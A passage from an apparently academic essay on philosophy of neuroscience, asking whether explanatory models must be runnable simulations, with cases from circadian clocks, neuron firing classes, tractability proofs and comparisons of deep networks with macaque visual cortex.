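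The network can still help to explain a particular spike, as the gas law helps to explain a burst balloon. We can delete an input and see whether the spike disappears. Beniaguev and colleagues also found that NMDA receptors at the cell's synapses help make it hard to imitate. These receptors pass more current when the membrane around them is already excited, so neighbouring inputs strengthen one another. When the researchers removed the receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer could imitate it.

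This is evidence that the receptors are responsible for much of the complexity. But the researchers had to remove them from the detailed simulation and train a new network on the result, because no part of the original network corresponded to the receptors.

### An exact test for the mapping

Kaplan and Craver require parts of the model to "correspond" to parts of the mechanism, but a sympathetic reader can find a correspondence almost anywhere. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) offer a stricter definition in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. In their account, a brain or an artificial network carries out a given computation only if changing a part of the system has the effect that the model predicts for changing the corresponding part of the model.

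An invented model has three variables, each of which is 0 or 1. F is 1 if a light flashes, C is 1 if a group of 100 cells is active, meaning that more than half of them fire, and B is 1 if the animal blinks. The model sets C equal to F and B equal to C, so in the model the flash activates the cells and the cells cause the blink. In one animal the cells do cause the blink, but in another the flash activates the same cells while a separate pathway causes the blink.

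| Experiment | Model | Animal whose cells drive the blink | Animal with a separate pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flash | No blink | No blink | No blink |
| Flash | Blink | Blink | Blink |
| Flash, with the cells silenced | No blink | No blink | Blink |
| No flash, with the cells activated | Blink | Blink | No blink |

A researcher who only showed flashes, watched for blinks and recorded from the cells would find that the model fits both animals perfectly. Silencing or activating the cells would show that the model is wrong about the animal with the separate pathway.

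Geiger and colleagues write the general condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the real system and H is the model. L_i is the system after an intervention i, such as silencing the cells, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the model, here setting C to 0. "Run" gives the values that all the variables then take, and τ translates the state of the real system into the model's variables. The equation has to hold for every intervention in the chosen set. When it does, a researcher who intervenes on the animal and translates the result gets the same values as one who translates the intervention and runs the model.

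Hodgkin and Huxley's sodium term passes a test of this kind. The model produces no impulse if G_Na is set to zero, and a real squid fibre produces none when its sodium channels are blocked with tetrodotoxin, a pufferfish poison.

A single variable in the model may correspond to several parts of the system. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, the model has a variable that is 1 when two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal and 0 when they differ. The network instead has two units, one that computes x₁ − x₂ and one that computes x₂ − x₁, and each outputs zero when its result is negative. Both units output zero when the inputs are equal, and only one does when they differ, so the model's variable corresponds to whether the two outputs match. A researcher who recorded only the unit for x₁ − x₂ would find it silent both when the inputs are equal and when x₂ is larger.

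The definition does not settle which translations to allow. Geiger and colleagues show that any one-to-one recoding of a system's variables meets the condition, provided the interventions are recoded too. For example, a researcher could describe two cells by the sum and difference of their firing rates instead of by the rates themselves. Changing the sum while keeping the difference fixed would then count as one intervention, though it changes both cells. Geiger and colleagues warn that looser rules about translation may allow too many claims about what a system represents. A modeller who wants to meet 3M still needs another reason, perhaps from anatomy, to treat the sum as a part of the mechanism.

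## Explanations that do not run

A model can run without explaining anything, as the table of owl sounds does when it leaves out how an owl finds a mouse. A single good explanation that nobody has to run would refute the claim that a model must run to explain. There are several candidates, and a defender of running models has a different reply to each.

### A short chain of causes

Textbooks explain in a few sentences how one nerve cell signals to another across a synapse, the narrow gap between them. An impulse reaches the end of the first cell's fibre and opens calcium channels there. Calcium flows in and makes small packets of a chemical, the transmitter, fuse with the cell's membrane and empty into the gap. The transmitter drifts across and attaches to receptors on the second cell, which let ions through and so change that cell's voltage.

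This is a verbal model, and it explains a good deal. Curare paralyses muscles by blocking the receptors, so the transmitter arrives but has no effect. If an experimenter removes the calcium around a nerve ending, impulses release almost no transmitter, but the muscle still responds to transmitter from a pipette. A student who knows only the textbook paragraph can work out both results.

A defender of running models could reply that the paragraph works because the chain is short and no step acts back on an earlier one. Each step is enough to bring about the next, so the end follows from the beginning. The same way of reading fails for the verbal account of the fly's clock, which contains a loop. A weaker reply is that the student runs the model in the head. Bechtel, in *Explaining Features of Fine-Grained Phenomena Using Abstract Analyses of Phenomena and Mechanisms*, calls this kind of reasoning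 "mental animation". But if mental animation counts as running, the demand that models run no longer excludes verbal ones.

The textbook paragraph also can't answer slightly harder questions about the synapse, such as whether a second impulse, arriving a few hundredths of a second after the first, empties more packets or fewer. Leftover calcium makes each packet more likely to empty, but the first impulse has already used some packets up. We can't tell from words alone which effect is larger, but we can with simple arithmetic. If ten packets are ready and the first impulse empties 20% of them, eight remain, and a second impulse that empties 30% of those releases 2.4 on average, compared with two for the first. If the first impulse empties 60%, only four remain, and even at 90% the second empties just 3.6 on average, compared with six for the first.

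### Why some pulse of light must upset the clock

A pulse of light shifts the daily rhythm of a fruit fly kept in darkness. The size of the shift depends on the phase of the fly's clock, which is the point it has reached in its cycle. After a very brief pulse, the new phase is close to the old one, so if experimenters try brief pulses at every hour of the cycle, the new phases also run through the whole cycle once. Biologists call this Type 1 resetting. In Type 0 resetting, the clock ends up near the same phase no matter when the pulse comes, so the new phases never go all the way around the cycle.

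Biologists at first thought that the two types belonged to different species. In 1970 the mathematical biologist Arthur Winfree showed that both occur in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Short pulses gave Type 1 and long ones Type 0. Bechtel describes how Winfree then used geometry to argue that one type cannot change smoothly into the other.

The start and end of the cycle are the same moment, so the new phases must make a whole number of complete trips around the cycle. That number is 1 for short pulses and 0 for long ones. If the clock always ended up with a definite phase, and small changes to the pulse made only small changes to that phase, gradually lengthening the pulse could never change the number of trips, because a whole number cannot change gradually. Since the number does change, a pulse of some length, given at some hour, must make the new phase jump or leave the clock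 with no definite phase. Winfree called this point a singularity.

We can represent the clock as a point moving around a circle of radius 1. The point's direction from the centre is the clock's phase. A pulse pushes the point a distance A to the right.

| Push A | Where the new directions lie | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All the way around | 1 |
| 1 | The leftmost point lands on the centre and has no direction | Singularity |
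| 2 | Within 30 degrees (two hours) of due right | 0 |

Winfree looked for the singularity in fly pupae. He put them into darkness at staggered times, gave them light pulses of different lengths, and recorded when the adult flies emerged. From these results he calculated that the singularity lay at a pulse of about 50 seconds, 6.8 hours after the start of darkness. In 44 further experiments with pulses close to this one, the daily peaks of emergence spread out and sometimes disappeared.

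Winfree's argument is formal, but it contains nothing to execute. He used a computer to fit a surface to his data, not to simulate the workings of a clock, which nobody knew in 1970.

Bechtel argues that once experiments had confirmed the singularity, the reasoning that led Winfree to predict it also explained why it had to exist. Some philosophers would say that Winfree only predicted it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. Bechtel seems right. The singularity exists because the clock resets in both ways, whereas the storm doesn't depend on the barometer. Winfree later used the same reasoning to show why some places in the ocean have no tides.

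A defender of executable models can fairly object that this geometric explanation leaves out how the light upsets the clock. Each fly emerges only once, so flies emerging at all hours could mean that every clock had stopped or that the clocks were running out of step. Biologists can't tell which from the geometry alone. They have to study the mechanism or record from single clocks, and they may well need a simulation to interpret the results.

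### Why unlike neurons fire alike

In 1948 Hodgkin passed steady currents into single nerve fibres from crabs. Some fibres, which he put in class I, fired very slowly when the current was just strong enough to make them fire, and sped up smoothly as he increased it. Class II fibres began firing at a higher rate, which changed little as the current increased.

Ross notes that later researchers found class I firing in crustacean motor neurons, in the rat hippocampus and in most neurons of the mammalian cortex. These cells are built very differently. There are over 100 kinds of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically has more than a dozen kinds of channel. So why do these cells all fire in the same way?

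Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell supplied the main part of the answer in 1986. A model of a class I neuron has a resting state and, not far from it, a threshold beyond which the neuron fires. Extra current brings the two together until they merge and vanish. The neuron then fires over and over, slowing down each time it passes the place where they used to be. Ermentrout and Kopell proved that a continuous change of variables turns any model with this kind of transition into the same equation, the canonical model:

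θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r

Here θ is an angle that measures how far the neuron is through its firing cycle, θ′ is its rate of change, and r represents the input current. If r is negative, the neuron settles at rest. If r is positive, θ′ is never zero and the neuron keeps firing. In that case θ′ is 2r at θ = 0, near the old resting state, and 2 at θ = π, during the spike. When r is 0.01, θ therefore changes 100 times more slowly near the old resting state than during the spike.

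Finding the firing rate does not require a simulation. Substituting x = tan(θ/2) gives x′ = x² + r, and solving this shows that one full cycle takes π/√r. The rate is therefore √r/π, which rises smoothly from zero as the input r increases, and doubles when r quadruples.

Ross concedes that the equation alone might only describe class I neurons, but argues that the proof that their differences disappear when the models are simplified explains the behaviour they share. Ross draws on the philosopher Robert Batterman, who separates asking why something happens in one case from asking why it happens in many different ones. A list of ion channels can explain why a particular rat neuron fires slowly near its threshold, but not why a crab neuron with other channels does the same.

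According to Ross, the canonical model fails the 3M requirement because θ stands for the whole neuron's behaviour and r for an external input. Kaplan and Craver had already dismissed appeals to patterns that recur in many systems, writing that noticing such a pattern "does nothing to explain the phenomenon" in the original system and only adds more phenomena that need explaining. That is a good answer to someone asking about one neuron, but Ross is asking about the pattern itself.

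A gap that matters more for the necessity claim is that the proof covers every model that makes the transition but does not explain why so many real neurons make it. A modeller will usually need a computer to find out whether a detailed model of a particular neuron makes the transition. A defender of running models can therefore argue that running them is part of applying the explanation, though not part of the proof.

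### Why a clock keeps going when simulations already show that it does

By 2005 biologists had a detailed diagram of the mammalian clock, with many genes and several interlocking feedback loops. Leloup and Goldbeter, among others, had turned such diagrams into programs, and the simulated clocks kept oscillating. Running the models did not settle why the mechanism oscillates, which Bechtel reports many researchers still found puzzling. The models could have dozens or even hundreds of equations, and nobody could see which parts of them were responsible for the oscillation.

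Some modellers disabled parts of a simulated clock to find out which loop was essential. They reached opposite conclusions because they had built their models differently.

Hiroki Ueda and colleagues simplified the diagram instead. Short stretches of DNA control when the cell copies each clock gene into RNA, and they come in three kinds, the E-box, the D-box and the RRE. Using a gene that makes cells glow, Ueda's group found that each kind is most active at a different time of day. The group then left out the individual genes and proteins and drew only the effects of the three kinds of control element on one another. This left two simple patterns, a delayed negative feedback loop and a repressilator, which is a ring of three elements in which each represses the next.

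A repressilator can oscillate because a change that travels round the ring comes back reversed. If the first element becomes more active, the second becomes less active, the third more active, and the first less active again. The same reversal happens in Goodwin's loop, where the gene has to magnify a wave eightfold to keep it going. In a ring of three identical repressors, one for each stage of the loop, the three share the magnification. Each has to double the wave (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), and the exponent n needs to be more than 2 instead of more than 8.

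Ueda's explanation is that the clock keeps oscillating because its organisation contains two patterns known to produce oscillations. A defender of running models will ask how anybody knew that they do. Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler simulated one of them, the repressilator, in 2000 and then built it from genes in bacteria, which glowed on and off with a period of several hours. The explanation therefore rests partly on an earlier simulation, although it didn't have to, because the exponent of 2 comes from algebra.

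The more serious problem is that both patterns oscillate only for some values of their constants. Finding them in the diagram shows how the clock could keep going, but further evidence is needed that the real values are suitable. The detailed simulations gave some evidence of this by making it plausible that the mechanism oscillates, but it took Ueda's analysis to identify the features that let it oscillate. Bechtel adds that Ueda's simplified diagram leaves out the slow steps that stretch the cycle to 24 hours, so it cannot explain the clock's period.

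### What a working program can leave unexplained

Marr thought that a program could work and still obscure the explanation. In a 1977 essay in *Artificial Intelligence*, he distinguished two types of theory. A Type 1 theory first sets out what a system computes and why, and leaves the choice of algorithm for later. A Type 2 theory describes many processes that act at once and have no simpler description than their interaction. Marr complained that most programs in artificial intelligence amounted to Type 2 theories. They could bury the key to a problem under the "mound of small administrative decisions" that every program needs.

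The owl program that compares two sound waves contains many such details. Its code specifies the size of the steps by which it slides one wave along the other, the number of sound samples it stores, and a rule for breaking ties. The method works because the difference in arrival time depends on the direction of the sound. This explanation fits in a sentence, but nothing in the code marks it as more important than the rule for ties.

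But Marr also thought that some problems might have no Type 1 theory, and suggested protein folding as a candidate. So many small forces matter at one moment or another that any simplified theory would leave out something crucial. For problems like this, a long simulation might be the best account anyone could have, which gives defenders of running models an argument. Marr warned that such problems are hard to identify, since failing to find a Type 1 theory doesn't show that there isn't one.

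The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta has described a family of explanations in neuroscience that, like Marr's Type 1 theories, concern what is computed and why. One of Chirimuuta's main cases is normalization, in which a neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of its neighbours. A simple version is

R = D/(σ + ΣD)

where D is the neuron's own input, ΣD is the total input to the whole group, and σ is a constant. Suppose σ is 1 and two neurons receive inputs of 2 and 1. Their responses are 0.5 and 0.25. If the inputs become ten times stronger, the responses rise only to about 0.65 and 0.32, and the first is still twice the second.

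A neuron can fire only so fast, while the contrast in natural scenes varies enormously. Normalization uses division to let neurons keep signalling which input is stronger without reaching their maximum firing rate. This is an efficient-coding explanation, which accounts for a computation by showing that it uses limited resources well. Different circuits can carry out the division, so describing one of them would not explain why normalization is so widespread.

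A mechanist can answer that this explains why normalization is worth having, but not how any neuron does it. Wajnerman Paz (2017) accepts that such cases call for some pluralism about explanation, but argues that they are compatible with some of the mechanists' general claims.

Running a model plays a small part here. Showing that normalization is efficient for real scenes requires calculating its effects on a large collection of images, but that calculation is about images and codes and need not step through what any circuit does. Chirimuuta's later work is more wary of taking simple models at face value. According to Figdor's *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, the central idea of Chirimuuta's book *The Brain Abstracted* is that neuroscience has to simplify in order to explain, and that it is dangerous to take the results literally.

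### Proofs that no brain could run a theory

A theory of foraging might say that, before leaving the nest, an animal finds an order in which to visit n feeding sites and return, such that the food it collects provides at least as much energy as the travel uses. *Theory Before the Test* works through a similar example. The number of possible orders grows from 120 with five sites to about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ with 20, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. Better methods need far fewer steps, but for every known method that always works, the number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of sites.

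Computer scientists call problems of this kind NP-hard. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains that if P ≠ NP, no method can solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size). Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no animal reliably solves the foraging problem for large numbers of sites, whatever algorithm its brain uses. Woensdregt and colleagues point out that such a theory is implausible even before anyone collects data.

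Running the theory would be a poor way to discover this. A program that tries every order handles five sites almost instantly, so a modeller who tested it only on small cases would see nothing wrong.

The proof can also help to repair the theory. One remedy in *Theory Before the Test* is to assume that the animal never plans for more than five sites. Another is to assume that each site holds plenty of food, at least c + c/n, where n is the number of sites and c is the highest cost of travel between any two places. The sites then hold at least (n + 1)c in total. The round trip has n + 1 legs, each costing at most c, so the food covers the cost of travel in any order, and the animal doesn't need to search for an order that works. The first remedy predicts that planning will break down above five sites, and the second predicts that it will break down when food is scarce.

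Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) argue for revising the original theory rather than defending it by claiming that the animal uses a shortcut that usually works. A shortcut that sometimes gives a different answer does not compute what the animal computes according to the theory. If the animal does use a shortcut, the theory should specify what problem that shortcut solves.

A defender of running models can reasonably reply that the proof counts against the theory because no brain could run it. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) requires that the cognitive system under study be able to carry out the computation in practice, whether or not scientists can. So tractability proofs support the demand that a brain be able to execute the process, but undermine the demand that scientists execute a model to learn something important about it. A proof that rules out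 a theory doesn't by itself explain how the animal forages. It begins to explain something when it leads to a repaired theory, such as one that accounts for why planning fails beyond a certain number of sites.

### Parts, boxes and sets of models

Mechanists regard some cases like these as sketches, which leave gaps for later research to fill with real parts, and others as not explanations at all. Craver holds that if the boxes in a box-and-arrow diagram don't correspond to parts of the mechanism, the diagram either redescribes the phenomenon or shows only how something could produce it.

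Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, disagrees. He discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Cummins. If you stare at a bright light and then look at a wall, you see an afterimage that seems to shrink as you walk towards the wall. Cummins explained this by breaking the ability to see the afterimage's size into the simpler abilities to register the size of the image on the retina, register the distance to the wall, and combine the two. The image on the retina stays the same size, so the apparent size falls with the distance. An afterimage that covers two degrees of the visual field should look about 7 centimetres wide at two metres and half that at one metre.

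The explanation mentions no parts of the brain, and a person can follow it without running anything. Craver would call it a how-possibly explanation. Weiskopf answers that whether an account is merely possible depends on the evidence for it, and psychologists can get evidence for each of the simpler abilities separately. For example, they could mislead people about the distance to the wall and see whether the afterimage changes size.

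Weiskopf's other examples are psychological models that do have components, though not ones that match places in the brain. ALCOVE, a model of how people sort things into categories, compares each new item with remembered examples. Its "attentional gates" give some features, such as colour, more weight than others. Probably no single spot in the brain is a gate, but Weiskopf points out that the gates meet Craver's own criteria for a real part. They have stable properties, several independent kinds of experiment can detect their effects, experimenters can manipulate them, and they are part of normal functioning.

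JIM, a model of object recognition whose units synchronise through infinitely fast links, is a harder case for Weiskopf. Its inventors admitted that this assumption was wrong. Weiskopf calls the links a useful fiction, since real brain areas do synchronise somehow. JIM may still explain what synchrony does for recognition, but not how the brain achieves synchrony.

ALCOVE and JIM are both computer programs, and Weiskopf sees it as a strength of ALCOVE that researchers can run it on new data and damage it to see what goes wrong. The two models are therefore evidence against the 3M requirement, but only the afterimage example is also evidence against the claim that explanations have to run.

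The philosopher Eric Hochstein proposed in 2016 that it is a mistake to look for a mechanistic explanation in any single model. On his view, the explanation is spread over a set of models, which may even contradict one another, and scientists' background knowledge, so no particular model has to run. For the fly's clock, the set would include the verbal account of the loop, which names the parts; Griffith's proof, which gives a condition for oscillation; and Goldbeter's program, which produces a 24-hour rhythm from plausible numbers.

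Defenders of running models could accept this and ask only that at least one model in each set run. That is reasonable for the clock, because Goldbeter found the rhythm by trying out values rather than by algebra. But explaining why curare paralyses a muscle does not require a set that includes a running model.

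## Models that perform the task from raw input

A macaque can recognise a chair from a tenth-of-a-second glimpse, at almost any angle and against almost any background. An explanation of how it does this is unlikely to fit in a paragraph like the one about the synapse. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021; journal version 2024) argue that a model of such an ability has to run. They add two conditions to Kaplan and Craver's 3M requirement and call the result 3M++. The model must perform the task on new inputs, and scientists may match it to a brain only by the kind of mapping that matches one animal's brain to another's. Cao and Yamins also want explanations to be intelligible, but they treat that as a separate question.

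### Running as a test of what to leave out

Every account of the brain leaves something out. An experimenter who counts a neuron's impulses ignores most of its chemistry, and textbook diagrams simplify synapses. So a critic who objects that a model lacks some feature of real neurons has to show that the feature matters for the phenomenon the model is meant to explain.

Cao and Yamins propose running a model to test whether it leaves out anything essential. If it can still recognise objects, nothing it lacks is indispensable for recognising them, and otherwise the modeller has removed too much. For instance, some analyses of brain connections treat each visual area as a single unit, and a model made of a few such units could hardly tell a chair from a boat in a photograph. The test has to use new photographs, because a stored table of photographs and labels could pass on familiar ones. Cao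 and Yamins describe a runnable abstraction as "a working instantiation" of the ability and not just a representation of it.

The models they have in mind are deep networks of units that obey

n_i(x) = N[Σ_j a_ji n_j(x) + b]

Here n_i(x) is the activity of unit i when the network receives image x. The unit multiplies the activity of each input unit by a weight a_ji, adds the results and a constant b, and applies a simple nonlinear function N, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. With that function, if the weights are 2 and −1 and b is zero, inputs of 3 and 4 give an output of 2, while inputs of 1 and 4 give zero. Physiologists had already found that a formula like this describes the firing rates of many visual neurons fairly well. The networks stack such units in layers and repeat the same units across the image, much as each area of the visual cortex processes all parts of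 the central visual field in the same way.

The argument works best for a model made by removing details from a description of the brain. In a deep network, by contrast, an engineer chooses the layers, and training finds weights that give the right answers. When such a network recognises chairs, we learn that its structure is enough for the task, but not that the brain's structure is similar. As the gerbil case showed, a program can do an animal's task by a different method, so the first condition isn't enough without the second.

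### Matching a model to a brain

The main pathway for recognising objects runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). No two monkeys have the same neurons in these areas, so a theory of "the" monkey visual system needs some way to translate between individuals. For the higher areas, researchers usually assume that the translation is linear:

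n_i^T(x) = Σ_j a_ji n_j^S(x)

The left side is the response of neuron i in a target monkey, T, to image x. The right side is a weighted sum of the responses of neurons in the same area of a source monkey, S. The weights must stay the same for every image. For example, a neuron in T might always fire at 0.6 times the rate of one neuron in S plus 0.3 times the rate of another.

To compare a network with a monkey, researchers put the units of one layer in place of the neurons of S. Cao and Yamins call this condition transform similarity. They defend treating a mixture of artificial units as the counterpart of a real neuron by arguing that researchers need the same kind of mixture to compare two monkeys, so they can't fairly ask more of a model.

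Linear maps are flexible, but they can't make any two sets of neural responses match. They match IT in one monkey to IT in another much better than they match V4 to IT within the same monkey. Cao and Yamins suspect that linear maps are still slightly too flexible, because they could change how many neurons in an area prefer faces, and real monkeys have large groups of such neurons. They say scientists should compare models with brains using whatever mapping turns out to be right for comparing animals with each other.

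This condition excludes the deep network that imitates a single cortical neuron, because its layers correspond to nothing inside the cell. It should also exclude a network with only one layer of units between input and output, even though such a network could pass the first condition. Mathematicians have proved that it can approximate whatever a deep network does if its layer is large enough. The layer may have to be enormous. Two units can fold a line in half, like a strip of paper, and ten layers of two units each can fold it into 1,024 segments. A single layer needs a separate unit for each of the 1,023 creases. A one-layer network might recognise chairs perfectly, but it would have no separate stages to correspond to V1, V4 and IT.

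However, the linear equation alone does not exclude this network. By the same theorem, weighted sums of units in a large enough layer could approximate the responses of every neuron in V4 and IT. The network would fail a test in the other direction, because no monkey's IT could predict all the extra units in the giant layer, whereas two monkeys' ITs can predict each other. Cao and Yamins say that the map should work both ways, but the best-known evidence for deep networks came from mapping in one direction only.

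### A network that predicted half of the variance

Much of that evidence comes from *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, by Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014). They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques looked at 5,760 images for 100 milliseconds each. The images showed objects from eight categories, including boats, chairs and faces, at many sizes, positions and angles on unrelated backgrounds.

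They then gave the same images to thousands of networks and measured how well each network sorted the objects and how well it predicted the IT recordings. Networks that sorted better also tended to predict better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with random settings and 0.78 among networks that Yamins and colleagues had tuned to sort well. The best of the tuned networks predicted the IT recordings as well as networks tuned specifically to predict them.

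Yamins and colleagues then built a stronger network with four layers and tuned it on objects and backgrounds different from those in the test images. It sorted the test images about as accurately as a simple classifier that used the IT recordings. After allowing for noise between repeated showings of an image, its top layer explained 48.5% of the variance at a typical IT site, about twice as much as the best earlier models. The layer below the top best matched V4, where it explained 51.7%. Neural data were used only to fit the weights of the final linear map from the network to the recorded responses.

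Yamins and colleagues also tested an oracle model, which is given the correct category. It predicted IT less well than the network did, and predicted almost nothing about V4. Cao and Yamins treat this as evidence that it matters whether a model can run, because the oracle model cannot start from pixels. But the earlier models also started from pixels and still did far worse than the new network, so the ability to run does not explain its advantage over them. Yamins and colleagues attribute that advantage to the combination of good performance and a layered design.

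Explaining half of the variance may be a better match than it sounds if another monkey's brain could not predict the rest either. Cao and Yamins therefore put the corrected figure at about 87%. This figure rests on only a personal communication that IT responses in two monkeys correlate at about 0.8 after a linear mapping. The arithmetic also seems wrong. The network's correlation of 0.7 is 87.5% of 0.8, but explained variance is the square of a correlation. The network explains 49% of the variance and the other monkey would explain 64%, so the network explains about 77% as much as the other monkey would. This comparison is fair only if both correlations include the same correction for noise.

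In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, a network's predictions correlated at 0.88 with noise-corrected IT responses. The network therefore also explained about 77% of the variance, but this figure does not account for differences between animals.

### Predicting in both directions

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, measured how well individuals predict one another and tested whether the right mapping is linear. They looked for the strictest set of mappings that still predicts one individual from another as accurately as possible. The individuals were 31 mice, a group of human volunteers in a scanner, and copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. The study did not include macaque IT, so it provides no replacement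 for the 0.8.

Linear maps from one copy of the network to another predicted the outputs of the middle layers only moderately well, but they did much better on the units' totals before the nonlinear step. A small example shows how the nonlinear step can cause this difference. Suppose two units in one copy have totals p and q, while two units in the other have totals p + q and p − q. Each pair is a linear mixture of the other. But if the nonlinear step replaces negative totals with zero, no linear map can always predict the output of the p + q unit from the first copy's outputs. When one of p and q is 1 and the other is 0, the p + q unit gives 1, so the map has to add the first copy's two outputs. When p is 1 and q is −0.5, those outputs are 1 and 0, which add up to 1, but the p + q unit gives 0.5.

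Thobani and colleagues call the pattern "zippering" because the copies diverge at each nonlinear step and converge again at the next layer's totals. They got much better predictions from a mapping that reverses the nonlinear step, applies a linear map, and then repeats the nonlinear step. An approximate version also predicted better than linear maps in the mice. It was not clearly better in the human scans, perhaps because a scanner cannot resolve single neurons. A method that pairs individual units did poorly in all three groups. So linear maps were a reasonable first choice, though probably not the final one, as Cao and Yamins had expected.

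Thobani and colleagues also tested predictions in both directions between networks and human brain scans. Training had encouraged nearby units in one network to respond alike, as nearby neurons in the cortex do. With linear maps, this network predicted the scans hardly better than networks without that arrangement, but the scans predicted its units clearly better than the other networks' units.

In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) tested whether recordings from macaque IT could predict the units of networks that explained about half of the variance in IT. Often, many units could not be predicted. The small sample of recorded neurons, which might miss relevant ones, does not seem to explain this failure, because maps between monkeys worked equally well in both directions. Like the giant one-layer network, though to a lesser degree, these networks seem to contain what is needed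 to predict IT plus a good deal that IT lacks. They therefore meet the standard of transform similarity in only one direction.

### What a good match leaves open

A model could also pass both halves without working as the brain does. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, accept that if a model captures how people do something, its activity should correlate with theirs. They object that many researchers instead infer the mechanism from the correlation, which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Their example is two clocks that look the same from the front, although one runs on clockwork and the other on a chip. You can use either clock to predict what the other will show, but you can't learn about gears by studying the chip.

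Comparing the insides of networks and brains as well as their answers helps, but a match between a layer and a brain area is still a correlation. It can support the conclusion that the two share a mechanism without proving it. How much support it gives depends on how often networks match well without sharing the mechanism. Suppose 10 of 100 networks share the brain's mechanism and all 10 match its activity well. If half of the other 90 match equally well, only 10 of the 55 networks that match well, or 18%, share the mechanism. If only one in twenty of the other 90 does, the share rises to 69%.

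Good matches between networks and brains seem to be common. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people watching three-second videos. In most visual regions, several networks with very different designs and training were effectively tied for the best score. With linear maps, in almost every region, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

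Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose this comparison with a second brain as the standard for models. They warn that limited data make the standard too easy to meet, because the measured similarity between two brains is a lower bound on the true similarity and can rise when researchers use a wider range of images.

Höfling and colleagues therefore added a harder test. Activity in one person's V1 closely resembles activity in another person's V1, resembles activity in V2 somewhat less, and resembles activity in each of the other regions to a typical degree. A network layer that stands for V1 should have the same profile of resemblances. The invented numbers below show how a layer could match V1 well and still fail the test.

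| Region in a second person | Match with the first person's V1 | Match with the network layer |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| V2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| V4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A region that responds to faces | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The two profiles correlate at only 0.32. The layer predicts V1 well but is a poor model of it, because it resembles everything else almost as much. In the real data, the profiles were very consistent from person to person, and none of the 47 networks matched that consistency. The V-JEPA 2 video networks, which had the best ordinary scores overall, did badly on this test in most regions. The test goes beyond 3M++ as Cao and Yamins stated it, but it follows their principle that a model should match a brain as well as brains match one another.

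The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues raised a different complaint in 2022. They argued that researchers should rely less on correlations and more on controlled experiments, in which they change one feature of an image and see how the network responds. In such experiments, many standard networks relied on texture where people rely on shape. If an image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, people usually see a cat, but these networks tend to classify it as an elephant.

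In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* (2025), Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues offer five guidelines for such disputes. The colleagues include Craver, who helped to write the 3M requirement. The group thinks the general question of whether deep networks explain vision is a bad one. People should first agree on what they mean by explanation, which phenomenon they want to explain, and which features of the network they are attributing to the brain. They should then ask how much the model explains, and how well anyone has to understand it. On this view, the texture result counts against particular networks as explanations of how people categorise objects. It doesn't rule out that another deep network could explain this, or that these networks explain something about how neurons respond.

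The guidelines also show that a deep network is most open to challenge on the order of its layers, which its supporters usually do attribute to the brain. Colaço and colleagues describe an experiment that tested this by feeding recorded brain activity into a network and checking whether it could still categorise the objects. If early layers do what early visual areas do, activity from an early area should work best in an early layer. Instead, even activity from early areas worked only when the researchers fed it into a late layer. This is stronger evidence than another correlation, because it tests whether the brain's activity can replace that of the layer that supposedly corresponds to it.

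Supporters can always build a better network, and Cao and Yamins expect them to add feedback connections, among other things. Guest and Martin see a double standard, because researchers count a network's successes as evidence that it works like a brain but usually respond to its failures by adjusting the network or its training. For example, engineers can change a photograph of a panda in ways that people don't notice and cause a network to misclassify it as a gibbon. Revising a model after a failure is normal science, and becomes a double standard only if researchers keep claiming that the old network explains what it got wrong.

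### Whether hard tasks leave room for other solutions

There is also a theoretical reason to expect networks and brains to work alike. A program could tell daytime photographs from night-time ones by many methods, such as measuring average brightness. Far fewer methods would let it recognise a thousand kinds of object from any angle. If harder tasks have fewer solutions, two systems that perform a hard task are more likely to resemble each other. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle. Yamins and Nayebi turned it into a set of theorems in *Contravariance Theory* (2026).

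They distinguish two ways networks can match. In weak alignment, a linear map plus a constant turns the totals in one network's layer into the totals in the other's. In strong alignment, each unit has its own counterpart in the other network, differing at most in scale. They prove that two networks that align weakly at two successive layers also align strongly at the first of these, for all the units the task uses.

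For example, the units with totals p and q align weakly with those with totals p + q and p − q. But the nonlinear step breaks the linear relation between the two pairs, so the next layers will generally not align unless the later layers are insensitive to the difference. Units that match one for one avoid this problem. If a layer has 100 units and no network of that design can do the task with fewer than 80 units in that layer, at least 80% of the units must match.

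A second theorem concerns networks that are "minimal", which roughly means that no unit duplicates the work of others. If two such networks align weakly at the last layer, they also align strongly at every earlier layer, except with some very special combinations of weights. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that artificial networks and brains will probably converge if both are minimal solutions to a hard enough task.

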